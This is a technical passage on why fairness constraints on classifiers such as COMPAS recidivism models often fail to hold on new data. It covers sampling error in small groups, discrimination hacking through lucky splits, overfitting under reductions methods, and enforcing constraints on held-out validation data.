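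Partial correction gave fairer results on new data in 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and method. This advantage may be partly luck if one tries several correction strengths and picks the best. In the detailed example, which used the Adult data, reweighing had little effect at any strength. NLinProg improved fairness but reduced accuracy, and no version came close to equal PPVs.

A simple calculation shows when a weaker correction should help. Suppose the true gap is G and the measured gap has a standard error of e. A correction that removes a fraction w of the measured gap leaves, on average, a squared gap of (1 − w)²G² + w²e². This is smallest when

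w = G² / (G² + e²)

Under COMPAS, the recall gap between Black defendants and the pooled group is 30 points, with a standard error of about 2.9 points in a training set containing 90% of the data. The best fraction of the gap to correct is 99%, so partial correction would be almost the same as full correction. If the true gap were 3 points, the best fraction would be about half. Partial correction is most useful when the gap is small, and it can't help a method that fails to remove a large one. This calculation ignores any loss of accuracy, which might be a separate reason to correct only part of the gap.

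### Retraining on other records

The warning about splits predates both experiments. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018, final version 2019), Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues compared several fairness methods on five datasets, two of them from ProPublica. They used ten different splits, each time training on two-thirds of the records and testing on the rest. Even a single method's results varied greatly between splits, and no method was best on all datasets. On the Adult data, the constraint by Zafar and colleagues had perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness between men and women, but its fairness varied so much that Friedler and colleagues thought it might be a less desirable choice. They recommended that researchers report results for a moderate number of random splits. The COMPAS results that Delaney and colleagues published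 six years after this advice first appeared came from a single split.

A later experiment isolated the effect of the training data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, kept the test data fixed and trained 101 random forests on resampled COMPAS training records. For each person in the test data, they calculated self-consistency, the probability that two of these forests make the same prediction. If B₀ forests predict no re-arrest and B₁ predict re-arrest, out of B in total, it is

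1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 when all 101 forests agree about a person and about 0.5 when they split evenly. It was below 0.7 for about half of the people tested, which means that at least 18 or so of the forests disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so whether they were flagged depended on which defendants happened to be in the training sample.

Cooper and colleagues found that arbitrariness was about equal across the racial groups they compared, and that the average gaps in error rates were fairly small. A classifier can therefore come close to group fairness even when many of its individual decisions are little better than coin flips. Cooper and colleagues also argue that most of the usual test datasets are close to fair before any intervention, once one allows for arbitrary predictions. On the COMPAS data, whether this holds must depend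 on the type of classifier and the groups compared. In the Michigan experiment, the unconstrained recall gap was at least 22 points, nearly five times its spread, so sampling error in the test data can't explain it.

### Choosing the result that looks fair

If a classifier looks fair on some splits and unfair on others, a firm can report the split that suits it. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and publishes the one that reaches statistical significance. A firm can also d-hack unintentionally. US law gives firms a reason to look for less discriminatory models, because a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be illegal if an alternative would serve the same business purpose with less disparity. A firm that searches many models in good faith and keeps the one with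 the smallest measured gap will tend to pick one whose gap is small partly by chance.

Black and colleagues showed this with mortgage records from Boston (2,754 people) and German credit records (1,000 people). They used Fairlearn to train four types of model for demographic parity between men and women, on ten random splits that each kept 20% of the records for testing. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of men and women who received a positive prediction. The lucky split is the one on which logistic regression had its smallest gap.

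| Model | Boston, average | Boston, lucky split | German, average | German, lucky split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

On the Boston data, logistic regression's average gap was about twice that of the other models, but on one split it looked like the fairest. The German example is weaker evidence that relying on one split can lead to a bad choice of model. The four models' average gaps were within about a point of each other, and each test set had only 200 people, so there may have been no real difference in fairness between them. The example does show that the size of a gap on one split can be misleading, since the gap was 0.8 points on one split but averaged 9.2. Black and colleagues found the same pattern with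 neural networks and with a method designed to protect combinations of groups, such as Black women.

A firm can also choose a favourable place. When Black and colleagues trained and tested models in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, a random forest had the smallest gap, at 1.0 point. In a more rural area nearby, its gap was 5.9 points, while the support vector machine had a smaller gap of 2.7. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. All of ProPublica's defendants come from one county, so a fairness result on its data may not hold in another county even if it holds on every split of that data.

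None of these demonstrations used the COMPAS data or examined what an actual firm had done. But the trick would be easy with the pooled group. As calculated earlier, a classifier with a true recall gap of 5 points has a 24% chance of passing a 2.5-point limit on a single test sample. With ten independent samples to choose from, the chance that it passes on at least one is 94%.

Black and colleagues propose four remedies:

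- Developers should use cross-validation and report confidence intervals for fairness, as they already can for accuracy.
- Vendors should give customers a simple tool for testing fairness on their own data, with help to label a small sample if outcomes are missing.
- Firms should record every analysis they ran before choosing a model, and could commit in advance to a test procedure.
- Regulators could test models on a population that the developer has not seen, much as they stress-test banks.

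Courts have long required people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is more than chance. Black and colleagues argue that a firm claiming its model is fair should meet a comparable standard.

Developers who commit to a test in advance cannot choose a lucky split, whatever the size of the groups. A secret test population also prevents this, but developers can gradually overfit to it if they test against it often, so Black and colleagues suggest updating it regularly or using several populations.

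Cross-validation helps less with a small group. It averages out the chance differences between splits, but every split reuses the same people, and ProPublica's file has 384 re-arrested members of the pooled group. Even if all of them served as test data, the recall gap with Black defendants would be uncertain by about ±5 points at COMPAS's rates. A regulator that built its own test population could reduce this uncertainty by including more people from small groups, but a customer testing a vendor's model on one county's defendants usually could not.

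## Tightening the constraint on the training data

When a classifier meets its limit on the training data but misses it on new people, a stricter limit in training might reduce the gap for new people too. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) tried this with COMPAS records, cutting the allowed gap from 10 points to 1 and then to 0.1. The gap on the training data fell almost to zero, but the gap on the test data stopped falling at about 7 points for race and 8 for gender.

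### From a constraint to weighted records

Chang and Shokri used the reductions method, the main in-processing method in Fairlearn. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) (a different team from Agrawal and colleagues) introduced it in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. It starts from the Lagrangian, a formula that merges the goal of accuracy and the constraints into one quantity:

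L = error + Σ λₖ × (gapₖ − cₖ)

The error is the share of training records the classifier gets wrong. For each constraint k, gapₖ is the measured gap, cₖ is the tolerance, and λₖ is a penalty weight of zero or more. A gap above its tolerance increases L, and a larger λₖ increases it more, so reducing the gap can lower L even when it adds errors. With suitable weights, minimizing L gives the most accurate classifier that meets every constraint.

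Nobody knows the right weights in advance, so Agarwal and colleagues find them through a repeated game. A learner chooses classifiers to make L small, and an opponent chooses weights to make L large. All constraints start with the same weight. The learner trains the best classifier for those weights. The opponent then measures the violations on the training data and shifts weight towards the constraints the classifier broke, up to a fixed total. The two repeat these steps until neither could gain more than a small preset amount by changing its average play. The final classifier picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each prediction, as in Chen and colleagues' neural network experiment.

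For fixed weights, minimizing L is the same as ordinary training in which some records count more than others, so the learner needs no special software. If the constraint is equal recall and the opponent puts a weight of 0.05 on the pooled group's recall being too low, Agarwal and colleagues' formula, applied to ProPublica's file, makes each re-arrested member of the pooled group count 1.83 times and every other re-arrested defendant 0.89 times. The same weight on the recall of Black defendants would make each re-arrested Black defendant count only 1.08 times. (These figures are calculated.) The formula divides by the group's share of the data, so in a small group it puts a lot of weight on classifying a few particular people correctly.

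Agarwal and colleagues also proved that, for most types of classifier, the extra violation among new people is at most roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training records behind the group's rate. Their theorem assumes that the tolerance scales the same way, growing as n shrinks, so it does not justify a very tight tolerance for a small group. For equal recall in the pooled group, the theorem would require a tolerance of at least 19 points even if all 384 re-arrested members were in the training data. This figure is also a calculation, based on a worst-case guarantee, and is far too pessimistic as a forecast. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used tolerances from 0.1 to 10 points.

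### Cutting the training gap to a fifth of a point

Chang and Shokri trained decision trees up to ten levels deep on half of 4,302 COMPAS records and tested them on the other half. They repeated this 20 times and averaged the results. The constraint was equalized odds, with one version for race and one for gender. The gap is the larger of the differences between groups in recall and in false positive rate, in percentage points.

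| Tolerance | Race, training | Race, test | Gender, training | Gender, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 9.7 | 13.3 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 13.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 8.0 |

Cutting the tolerance from 10 points to 1 nearly halved the test gap for race. The next tenfold cut, to 0.1 points, reduced the race gap by only 0.6 points and the gender gap by 0.3. Test accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout. Some training gaps slightly exceeded the tolerance, probably because the reductions method compares each group with everyone rather than with the other group.

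The constraint narrowed the racial gap in recall by more than the table's first row suggests. The same paper's subgroup results show that the unconstrained trees' recall on test data was 60.0% for non-white and 42.2% for white defendants, a gap of 17.8 points. The table's 13.3 is an average of absolute gaps, which cannot be smaller than the gap between the averages, so it must be too low if the subgroup results are right. Measured from 17.8 points, the tightest constraint removed more than 60% of the test gap.

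The subgroup results also show why the test gap stopped falling. The next table gives recall in percent, along with the calculated drops in recall from training to test. The groups are identified from their sizes and re-arrest rates.

| Re-arrested defendants | No constraint, training | No constraint, test | Fall | Tolerance 0.1, training | Tolerance 0.1, test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
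| Non-white | 74.2 | 60.0 | 14.2 | 70.8 | 56.8 | 14.0 |
| White | 61.4 | 42.2 | 19.2 | 70.8 | 50.3 | 20.5 |
| Men | 71.6 | 57.8 | 13.8 | 71.5 | 57.2 | 14.3 |
| Women | 72.7 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 71.6 | 49.9 | 21.7 |

Recall is lower on the test data than on the training data for every group because the trees overfit, but it drops more for some groups than for others. The test gap between two groups is their training gap plus the difference between their drops. At the tightest tolerance, the training gap in recall for race is zero, but recall drops by 20.5 points for one group and 14.0 for the other, leaving a test gap of 6.5 points. A tighter tolerance can only shrink the training gap, which is already zero.

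The drops are larger in the groups with fewer records. Each training half had about 340 re-arrested white defendants and 680 non-white ones. Split by gender, it had about 160 re-arrested women and 860 men. Without a constraint, women's recall was one point higher than men's in training but 11 points lower on the test data. A constraint on recall therefore had almost nothing to correct in training, even though recall was the measure on which men and women differed most in testing. The constraint acted mainly on false positives, where the training gap was 9.5 points. This helps explain why the gender gap on the test data barely changed.

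Chance in the test data is not the main reason for the remaining race gap. Even a perfectly fair tree would show an average gap of about 3.4 points in test sets of this size, because the gap is an absolute difference and chance errors in either direction count towards it. But the subgroup figures average recall over 20 splits, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel, and these averages still differ by 6.5 points.

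The pooled group was probably not in this experiment. Chang and Shokri describe the groups as white and non-white, but white defendants make up 40% of their records, which matches the white share among Black and white defendants alone. In ProPublica's full file, the white share is 34%. The re-arrested women are a better guide to what might happen to the pooled group, because an even split of ProPublica's file would put about 190 of the pooled group's re-arrested members in the training data, only slightly more than the number of re-arrested women here.

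### Does the constraint make a model memorize?

Chang and Shokri argue that the constraint itself adds to the overfitting. If a model cannot find a general pattern in a small or difficult subgroup, it can still satisfy the constraint by memorizing the subgroup's training records. They measured memorization by how much a model's loss on a record (its penalty for a poor prediction) differs depending on whether the record is in the training data.

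The clearest evidence comes from artificial data with 2,500 records, in which the worst-served subgroup made up 2%, or about 25 records in each training half. Neural networks were trained on 30 random halves of the data, with and without the constraint. The constraint raised average accuracy on this subgroup from 47.8% to 81.2% in training, but only from 41.6% to 53.8% on the test data. Memorization doubled in the subgroup but barely changed elsewhere. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, the overall gap was 0.1 points in training and 27.5 points on the test data.

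Law school records show a similar pattern in real people. The trees predicted who would pass the bar exam, and white students who failed made up 2.7% of the data. The constraint raised the share of these students that the trees identified from 43.4% to 54.3% in the training data, but only from 10.8% to 11.8% among new students.

For the COMPAS data, Chang and Shokri measured memorization indirectly, with a membership inference attack, which uses a model's loss on a record to predict whether the record was in the training data. A model has an unusually low loss on a record it has memorized. For re-arrested white defendants, the constraint on race raised the attack's accuracy from 61.1% to 64.8%, where random guessing would give 50%. The rise was about 2 points in the other three subgroups. For re-arrested women, the constraint on gender did not change the attack's accuracy.

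This is only weak evidence that the constraint caused memorization on COMPAS, and the recall table adds little to it. Recall for white defendants already fell by 19.2 points without a constraint. With the constraint, that fall grew by only 1.3 points, and the fall for women shrank. Most of the gap that remained on the test data came from ordinary overfitting, which the constraint could not measure and did not remove.

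### A model with no training errors

A model that has memorized its training data makes no errors on it, so it already meets any limit on differences in error rates between groups in that data. The reductions method then has no violation to penalize and produces the same model it would have without the constraint. Demographic parity is an exception because even a perfect classifier can violate it.

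Delaney and colleagues compared the two toolkits in this situation, using equal opportunity as the constraint and the default settings for each type of model. Fairlearn imposed the constraint on the training data, while OxonFair chose its thresholds on separate validation data. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Model and data | Fairlearn, training gap | Fairlearn, test gap | OxonFair, test gap | Test accuracy, Fairlearn / OxonFair |
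|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult | 0 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 81% / 81% |
| Random forest, Adult | 0 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 86% / 86% |
| XGBoost, heart attack patients | 0 | 11.8 | 2.9 | 89% / 87% |

All three Fairlearn models had 100% accuracy in training. The comparison fairly demonstrates the problem, but it is a harsh test of Fairlearn because few careful users would let a single decision tree grow until it memorized the data. For the third row, Delaney and colleagues also deliberately made the data less fair by dropping half of the men without complications.

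Large neural networks routinely reach zero training error. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) calls the result an "illusion of fairness". It tested MinDiff, a method that adds a penalty for differences between groups, and found that the penalty stops having an effect once the network fits every record. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), networks trained with a fairness constraint were sometimes less fair on test data than networks trained without one. In one experiment with chest X-rays, a penalty that narrowed the gap between the sexes widened the gap between age groups.

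Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) later measured the same effect on COMPAS with networks of ordinary size in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They compared the gap between men and women on the training data with the gap on the test data as they increased the number of training records. Every method had a larger gap on the test data, especially when there were few records. Compared with a network trained for accuracy alone, some fairness methods made this difference slightly smaller, and others made it up to twice as large.

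### Simpler models

One reply is that the model is at fault, not the constraint. A model that cannot memorize its training data makes similar errors on the people in that data and on new people, so a limit met in training should roughly hold afterwards. Delaney and colleagues concede much of this, writing that methods for tabular data (rows and columns, like ProPublica's file) "need not overfit" if users tune them carefully. When they required at least 20 records in each leaf of a random forest on the Adult data, errors were broadly similar across the training, validation and test data. They also describe OxonFair as largely comparable with Fairlearn on simple tabular data when the aim is accuracy and a standard fairness measure.

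Agarwal and colleagues' tests fit this view. They applied the reductions method to logistic regression and boosted decision trees on four datasets. One contained 7,918 COMPAS records of Black and white defendants, a quarter of which were used for testing. On most of the data, the gaps on new people shrank substantially with little loss of accuracy. Zafar and colleagues' logistic regression used only five features, and its gaps were similar in training and testing.

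For neural networks, regularization partly serves the same purpose. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* reports that MinDiff worked in networks too small to fit every record. With regularization, such as stopping training early, large networks trained with MinDiff became fairer than the small ones. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes training the network normally and then adjusting only its last layer for fairness. *FIFA* (2022) keeps the reductions method but modifies the training objective so that fairness carries over better to new data.

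A simple model can also equalize groups by doing worse on one of them. When Chang and Shokri limited the law school trees to five levels, the constraint brought the share of failing students they identified to about 13% in both groups. That share rose from 9.2% for white students and fell from 33.4% for the others. Chang and Shokri found a similar result on their artificial data when they replaced the reductions method with post-processing, which cannot memorize in the same way. On new records, post-processing left a gap of 7 points between the two subgroups with the negative outcome, compared with 30 for the reductions method, but it did so by cutting accuracy in the better-served subgroup from 85% to 48%.

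A simpler model also does nothing about the sampling error in a small group's recall.

### Training methods from 2025 and 2026

Besides overfitting, there is a mathematical problem. The share of people flagged changes in jumps, because each person is either flagged or not. Most training algorithms improve a model through many small adjustments, which requires a quantity that changes smoothly. They therefore constrain a surrogate, a smooth stand-in such as Zafar and colleagues' covariance. A model can satisfy the constraint on the surrogate while violating the real limit, even on its own training data.

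Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, replaced the jump from 0 to 1 with a steep S-shaped curve. They proved that if the surrogate gap is at most ε, and every person's value on the curve is within γ of 0 or 1, the true gap in the share flagged on those records is at most ε + γ. For example, if the surrogate gap is 1 percentage point and all values are within 0.02 of 0 or 1, the true gap is at most 3 percentage points. A steeper curve moves people's values closer to 0 or 1, which tightens the guarantee. In tests on the Adult and law school data, the steep curves met the chosen limits on the ratio of positive predictions almost exactly, while a gentler version of the sigmoid, a common S-shaped curve, missed them by a wide margin.

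The published fairness results are for the training data, so they show that the surrogate works but not that the limit holds for new people. Khatti and colleagues state that test results were similar, but their plots compare training and testing only for accuracy. Their results also show that meeting a limit exactly can remove most of a classifier's advantage over giving everyone the same prediction. When they imposed two fairness limits at once on the Adult data, accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 75.6% for predicting a low income for everyone.

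Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, removed the tolerance and required groups to be exactly equal on the surrogate. On ten random splits of the COMPAS data, with demographic parity as the aim, exact equality gave the smallest disparity between groups. A tolerance of 0.01 points did about as well, while a tolerance of 1 point left noticeably more disparity. This doesn't contradict Chang and Shokri, since the share of people flagged doesn't depend on fitting the outcomes and is less prone to overfitting than recall. Barthakur and Chamon's theoretical guarantee is also weaker for small groups, because their bound on the error from limited data loosens as the smallest sample behind any constraint shrinks. The bound multiplies this error by one plus the sum of the penalty weights, so constraints that are hard to meet, which need large weights, loosen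 it further.

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026) report both training and test results in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. They trained small networks to predict whether people in Oklahoma earned over $50,000, while limiting the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. They used 80% of the 17,917 census records for training and 10% for testing. The table gives their score for unequal error rates, averaged over ten runs. A score of zero means equalized odds.

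| Method | Training score | Test score | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.124 | 0.155 | 20.9% |
| Fixed penalty (Fairret) | 0.128 | 0.141 | 21.1% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.112 | 0.114 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.091 | 0.108 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.103 | 0.123 | 23.9% |
| Switching Subgradient | 0.139 | 0.168 | 21.2% |

The two augmented Lagrangian methods add a penalty on the squared violation to the Lagrangian. The smoothed version also limits abrupt changes to the network, and it cut the test score by 30% but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Switching Subgradient reduces the violation whenever it is too large and improves accuracy otherwise. It met the constraint best but had the most unequal error rates, because equal average loss does not guarantee equal recall or false positive rates.

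Every method scored worse on the test data than in training, but the score of the network without a constraint fell by at least as much. The constraints therefore seem to have caused no extra overfitting with over 14,000 training records and a small network. A second experiment divided people in Virginia into five groups by marital status. The fixed penalty met all five limits in training but eventually broke the limit for divorced people on the test data. The three constrained methods stayed within their limits.

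Recent results on COMPAS are less encouraging. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) compares several existing methods. One of them, ConstrainS, reduced the gap in error rates from 24.2 to 15.4 points, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.4%. The remaining gap is about six times the 2.5-point tolerance.

Laakom and colleagues proved an upper bound on the expected difference between training and test gaps that depends on group sizes. For demographic parity, the bound is tightest when the groups are equally large. For equalized odds, it depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome. They therefore drew half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS records and race as the protected attribute, this cut the test gap from 1.7 to 0.5 points for one method, from 5.5 to 1.6 for another, and only from 15.1 to 14.2 for a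 third.

These gaps are differences in average scores, not in the shares of people flagged. If 2,500 test defendants were split into two equal groups and half were flagged, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.6 points in the shares, so a gap of 0.5 would be implausibly small. The table also omits accuracy. Balancing the batches may still help a small group during training, but it does so by showing the network the same few people more often. With 250 training records, the first method's gap fell only from 5.3 points to 4.5.

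## Enforcing the constraint on held-out data

When overfitting hides a gap between groups in the training data, a constraint enforced on that data cannot correct it. Researchers can instead enforce the constraint on held-out validation data, but splitting the records this way leaves fewer for both training and enforcement, which matters most for a small group.

### A complicated model and a simple correction

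Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) developed this idea for equalized odds in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*. They divide the data in half and use one half to train the most accurate classifier whose gaps between groups in recall and false positive rate stay within a tolerance. On the other, they fit a correction that changes some predictions at random, like the equalized-odds post-processing that Agrawal and colleagues tested.

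With two groups, the correction consists of only four probabilities, two for each group. That leaves little room to fit chance patterns in the data, which a neural network with thousands of parameters can do.

The correction can produce a much less accurate classifier than enforcing fairness during training. Suppose half of all people are re-arrested, group membership matches the outcome for 95% of them, and one other feature matches it for 90%. The most accurate classifier ignores the feature and flags everyone in one group and nobody in the other. A correction that uses only the prediction and the group cannot distinguish between members of a group, so it can equalize the error rates only by treating everyone alike, which is right half of the time. A classifier that used only the other feature would satisfy equalized odds and be right 90% of the time. Woodworth and colleagues also proved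 that if the trained classifier's gaps are at most α, removing them adds at most α to the error rate.

Their procedure is mainly a theoretical benchmark, because its training step requires finding the most accurate classifier, which is computationally infeasible for almost any useful type of model. The correction is easy to compute and needs only each person's prediction, group and outcome, so a county could refit it to new records without retraining the classifier.

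### Two players with different records

In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta, Woodworth and colleagues (2018) extend the idea to constraints that may have no simple correction. They start from the Lagrangian game that Agarwal and colleagues used, in which one player fits the model and the other sets the penalty weights, but they give the two players different data. The first player fits the model on training data, while the second measures violations on validation data and raises the weight of any constraint the model breaks there. If the model satisfies a constraint only by memorizing training records, the violation remains on the validation data and the penalty keeps rising.

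Cotter and colleagues treat the penalty weights as hyperparameters, which are settings, such as model size, that researchers already tune on validation data.

The players also use different versions of each constraint. The player that fits the model uses a smooth stand-in that is never smaller than the true violation, while the player that sets the weights can use the actual counts. In the main algorithm, the weights on prediction error and on all the constraints add up to one, so violating a constraint shifts weight from prediction error to that constraint. A second algorithm keeps the ordinary Lagrangian and adds the stand-ins and the separate datasets. Both algorithms save 100 versions of the model during training and then look for the random mixture that best meets the constraints. With four constraints, the mixture needs at most five versions.

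### The COMPAS experiment

Cotter and colleagues used 4,110 COMPAS records for training and 2,026 for testing. They trained a neural network with 50 hidden units, choosing one larger than necessary so that it would overfit. The constraints covered Black, white, female and male defendants, groups that overlap. Each group's recall could be at most 5% higher than overall recall. The calculations below assume this means 5 percentage points.

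The one-dataset versions used all 4,110 records for both players, while the two-dataset versions gave each player half. The table gives averages over 100 runs. A violation is the amount by which the worst group exceeded its limit, so a negative number means every group was below its limit. The second column gives the violation on the records the constraint used, or on the training data if there was no constraint.

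| Method | Violation before testing | Training error | Test violation | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.004 | 21.6% | 0.046 | 35.3% |
| Main algorithm, one dataset | −0.005 | 21.6% | 0.038 | 35.3% |
| Main algorithm, two datasets | −0.003 | 15.4% | 0.004 | 37.8% |
| Ordinary Lagrangian, one dataset | −0.005 | 21.6% | 0.029 | 34.9% |
| Ordinary Lagrangian, two datasets | −0.003 | 15.1% | 0.006 | 37.8% |

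With one dataset, the constraint had little to correct because the unconstrained network exceeded the limit by only 0.4 points on the training data, though it did so by 4.6 points on the test data. With two datasets, the main algorithm's test violation fell from 3.8 points to 0.4, but it made about 51 more wrong predictions among the 2,026 people. With the ordinary Lagrangian, the violation fell from 2.9 points to 0.6, with about 59 more wrong predictions.

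Most of the lost accuracy probably came from the smaller training set. With one dataset, adding the constraint did not raise the test error. A network with 32 features and 50 hidden units has about 1,700 parameters, and each two-dataset network learned from only 2,055 records. These networks fitted their training records better than the other networks did, but they did worse on new people. An unconstrained network trained on 2,055 records would show how much of the loss came from using less data, but Cotter and colleagues did not report one. A simpler model might have avoided much of the problem. The logistic regression by Zafar and colleagues, with five features and a somewhat different sample, had an error of about 33%.

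The 100 runs split the training records differently but always tested on the same 2,026 people, so averaging the runs did not remove the sampling error in the test data. If Black defendants were the group over the limit and recall was near 60%, that error would work out to about ±2.7 points. The true violation with two datasets could therefore be 2 or 3 points. The comparison between methods is more reliable because all of them were tested on the same people.

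A model can also meet this limit and still have large gaps in recall between groups. Black defendants make up 58% of the re-arrested people in ProPublica's file. If their recall is 5 points above the overall rate, it is 12 points above the rate for all other defendants.

Cotter and colleagues did not constrain any small racial group. Constraining the pooled group would not have helped it, because the rule only limits recall that is too high. The pooled group's recall under COMPAS is 21 points below the overall rate, so it would pass. Women were probably the smallest constrained group, with about 150 re-arrested members in each half if their share was the same as in Chang and Shokri's data. Cotter and colleagues report only the worst violation, so their results do not show how well the limit held for women.

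The benefit varied in the three other experiments on real data. With the main algorithm, the test violation fell from 1.1 points to 0.5 on the Adult data, and a linear model of crime rates in American communities went from exceeding its limit by 2.2 points to meeting it. For a model that matched Google's business listings, the violation barely changed, from 7.3 points to 7.2. That experiment had by far the most groups, with a required recall of at least 95% in each of 16 countries. Some of those countries may have had few records, which would make this experiment the closest of the four to the problem of the pooled group, but Cotter and colleagues do not give the number of records per country.

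### Why the bound does not depend on the model

Cotter and colleagues also proved a generalization bound, which limits how far a violation measured on the validation data can be from the true one. If a researcher trains a list of classifiers without looking at the validation data, the validation records are an ordinary random sample for each classifier, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the likely error. Making the limit hold for every classifier at once loosens it, but only in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of classifiers.

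To get such a list, Cotter and colleagues restrict the penalty weights to a finite grid. Each point on the grid leads to one classifier, which depends only on the training data. The validation data influence which points the game visits, but not which classifier belongs to a point. The list is therefore no longer than the grid, whether the model has ten adjustable numbers or ten million. With probability 1 − δ, the error is less than

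B × √( [m ln(10B̃ / ε) + ln(2m / δ)] / 2n )

Here n is the number of validation records and m is the number of constraints. B is the range of values that one person can contribute to a constraint. B̃ is the largest absolute value that one person can contribute to any quantity in the game, and ε is the precision with which the algorithm solves the game. The grid has at most (10B̃ / ε)^m points, and the logarithm of this bound is the first term in the square brackets.

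Woodworth and colleagues had obtained a bound of this kind for their correction. They also showed that complexity can matter without the correction, by constructing a case in which training with the constraint alone leaves a gap on new people that grows with the number of classifiers to choose from.

The bound by Cotter and colleagues limits only how much the constraint violation can differ between the validation data and new people. It does not ensure that the model meets the constraint on the validation data, where the violation was 4.0 points for the business listings. Accuracy still depends on the model's complexity, as the COMPAS results show. The proofs cover idealized algorithms, not the practical ones used in the experiments. One assumes a near-perfect optimizer, and the other assumes a kind of convexity that neural networks lack.

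### What the bound means for the pooled group

The range B makes the bound much weaker for a small group. Recall is an average over a group's re-arrested members, but the game uses averages over everyone. To convert between them, Cotter and colleagues divide each member's contribution by the share of all people who are both in the group and re-arrested. B is one divided by this share. In ProPublica's file, the share is 5.3% for the pooled group, which gives a B of 18.8, and 26.4% for Black defendants, which gives 3.8. The bound is therefore about five times looser for the pooled group.

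The next table shows figures calculated from the formula for 2,055 validation records, half of the training data in the COMPAS experiment. The calculations use δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and B̃ = 18.8. The last row adds a constraint on the pooled group to the original four.

| What the bound covers | Black defendants | Pooled group |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier, chosen in advance | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| The game with one constraint | 0.22 | 1.08 |
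| The game with five constraints | 0.44 | 2.16 |

Two recall rates cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1.08 or 2.16 rules nothing out. Even for a single classifier not tuned on the validation data, the bound allows an error of 56 percentage points in the pooled group.

The actual error would be far smaller. About 109 of the 2,055 people would be re-arrested members of the pooled group, and at a recall of 42% the usual 95% margin for them is ±9.2 points. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser bound because it uses only the range of possible contributions, not the fact that about 95% of people cannot contribute anything close to 18.8. Applied to recall among the 109 members alone, the same inequality gives 13 points, and for Black defendants it gives 6.

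The factor of five therefore comes partly from the proof. Woodworth and colleagues measure each group's rates within that group, and their bound is proportional to √(1 / nP), where P is the share of people who are in a given group and have a given outcome. By that formula, the pooled group's bound is only 2.2 times as loose as the one for Black defendants, which is also the ratio of the two groups' standard errors.

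No proof can remove the dependence on P altogether because, as Woodworth and colleagues point out, a researcher needs enough people from a rare group even to detect a gap. Under their worst-case formula, a researcher would need about 194,000 people to tell, with 95% confidence, whether a classifier is perfectly fair or has a 10-point gap between the pooled group and everyone else. They regard this as a reason to collect more records about minorities.

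### When to give up training data

Enforcing the constraint on the training data uses every record but leaves in the bias from overfitting. Held-out data removes most of that bias, but it includes fewer people, so sampling error is a larger problem when few records are available.

Delaney and colleagues used the same COMPAS records to train their model and to enforce the constraint. Those records included about 258 re-arrested members of the pooled group. At COMPAS's rates, the estimated recall gap between the pooled group and Black defendants has a standard error of 3.3 points if all the records are used for the constraint, and 4.7 points if only half are. If overfitting shifts the gap measured on training data by b points, the expected squared error is 3.3² + b² with all the records and 4.7² with a held-out half. Holding out half therefore gives the constraint a better estimate of the gap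 only if b is more than 3.3 points. This rough calculation ignores the accuracy lost by training on fewer records.

Chang and Shokri's decision trees were beyond this point. At the tightest tolerance, overfitting distorted their recall gaps by 6.5 points for race and 7.4 for gender. For trees like these, holding out half the data should give a better constraint. Zafar and colleagues' logistic regression had similar gaps in training and testing, so holding out data would have helped little. Delaney and colleagues did not publish the training gaps for the XGBoost model in OxonFair's experiment, so it is unclear whether that model was beyond this point.

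Delaney and colleagues had some grounds for setting the thresholds on the training data. OxonFair sets one threshold per group, a correction about as simple as the one Woodworth and colleagues proposed, so the thresholds are unlikely to overfit badly. But Woodworth and colleagues fit their correction on records the classifier has not seen. If the classifier scores its own training records more accurately than new ones, even three thresholds will be wrong for new people. Delaney and colleagues also set the thresholds on the COMPAS training data in a separate test with only two racial groups, and the results on accuracy and equal opportunity were comparable to or better than those of other toolkits. This suggests that using the same records to train the classifier and set the thresholds can work reasonably well with two large groups.

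### Recent work on splitting

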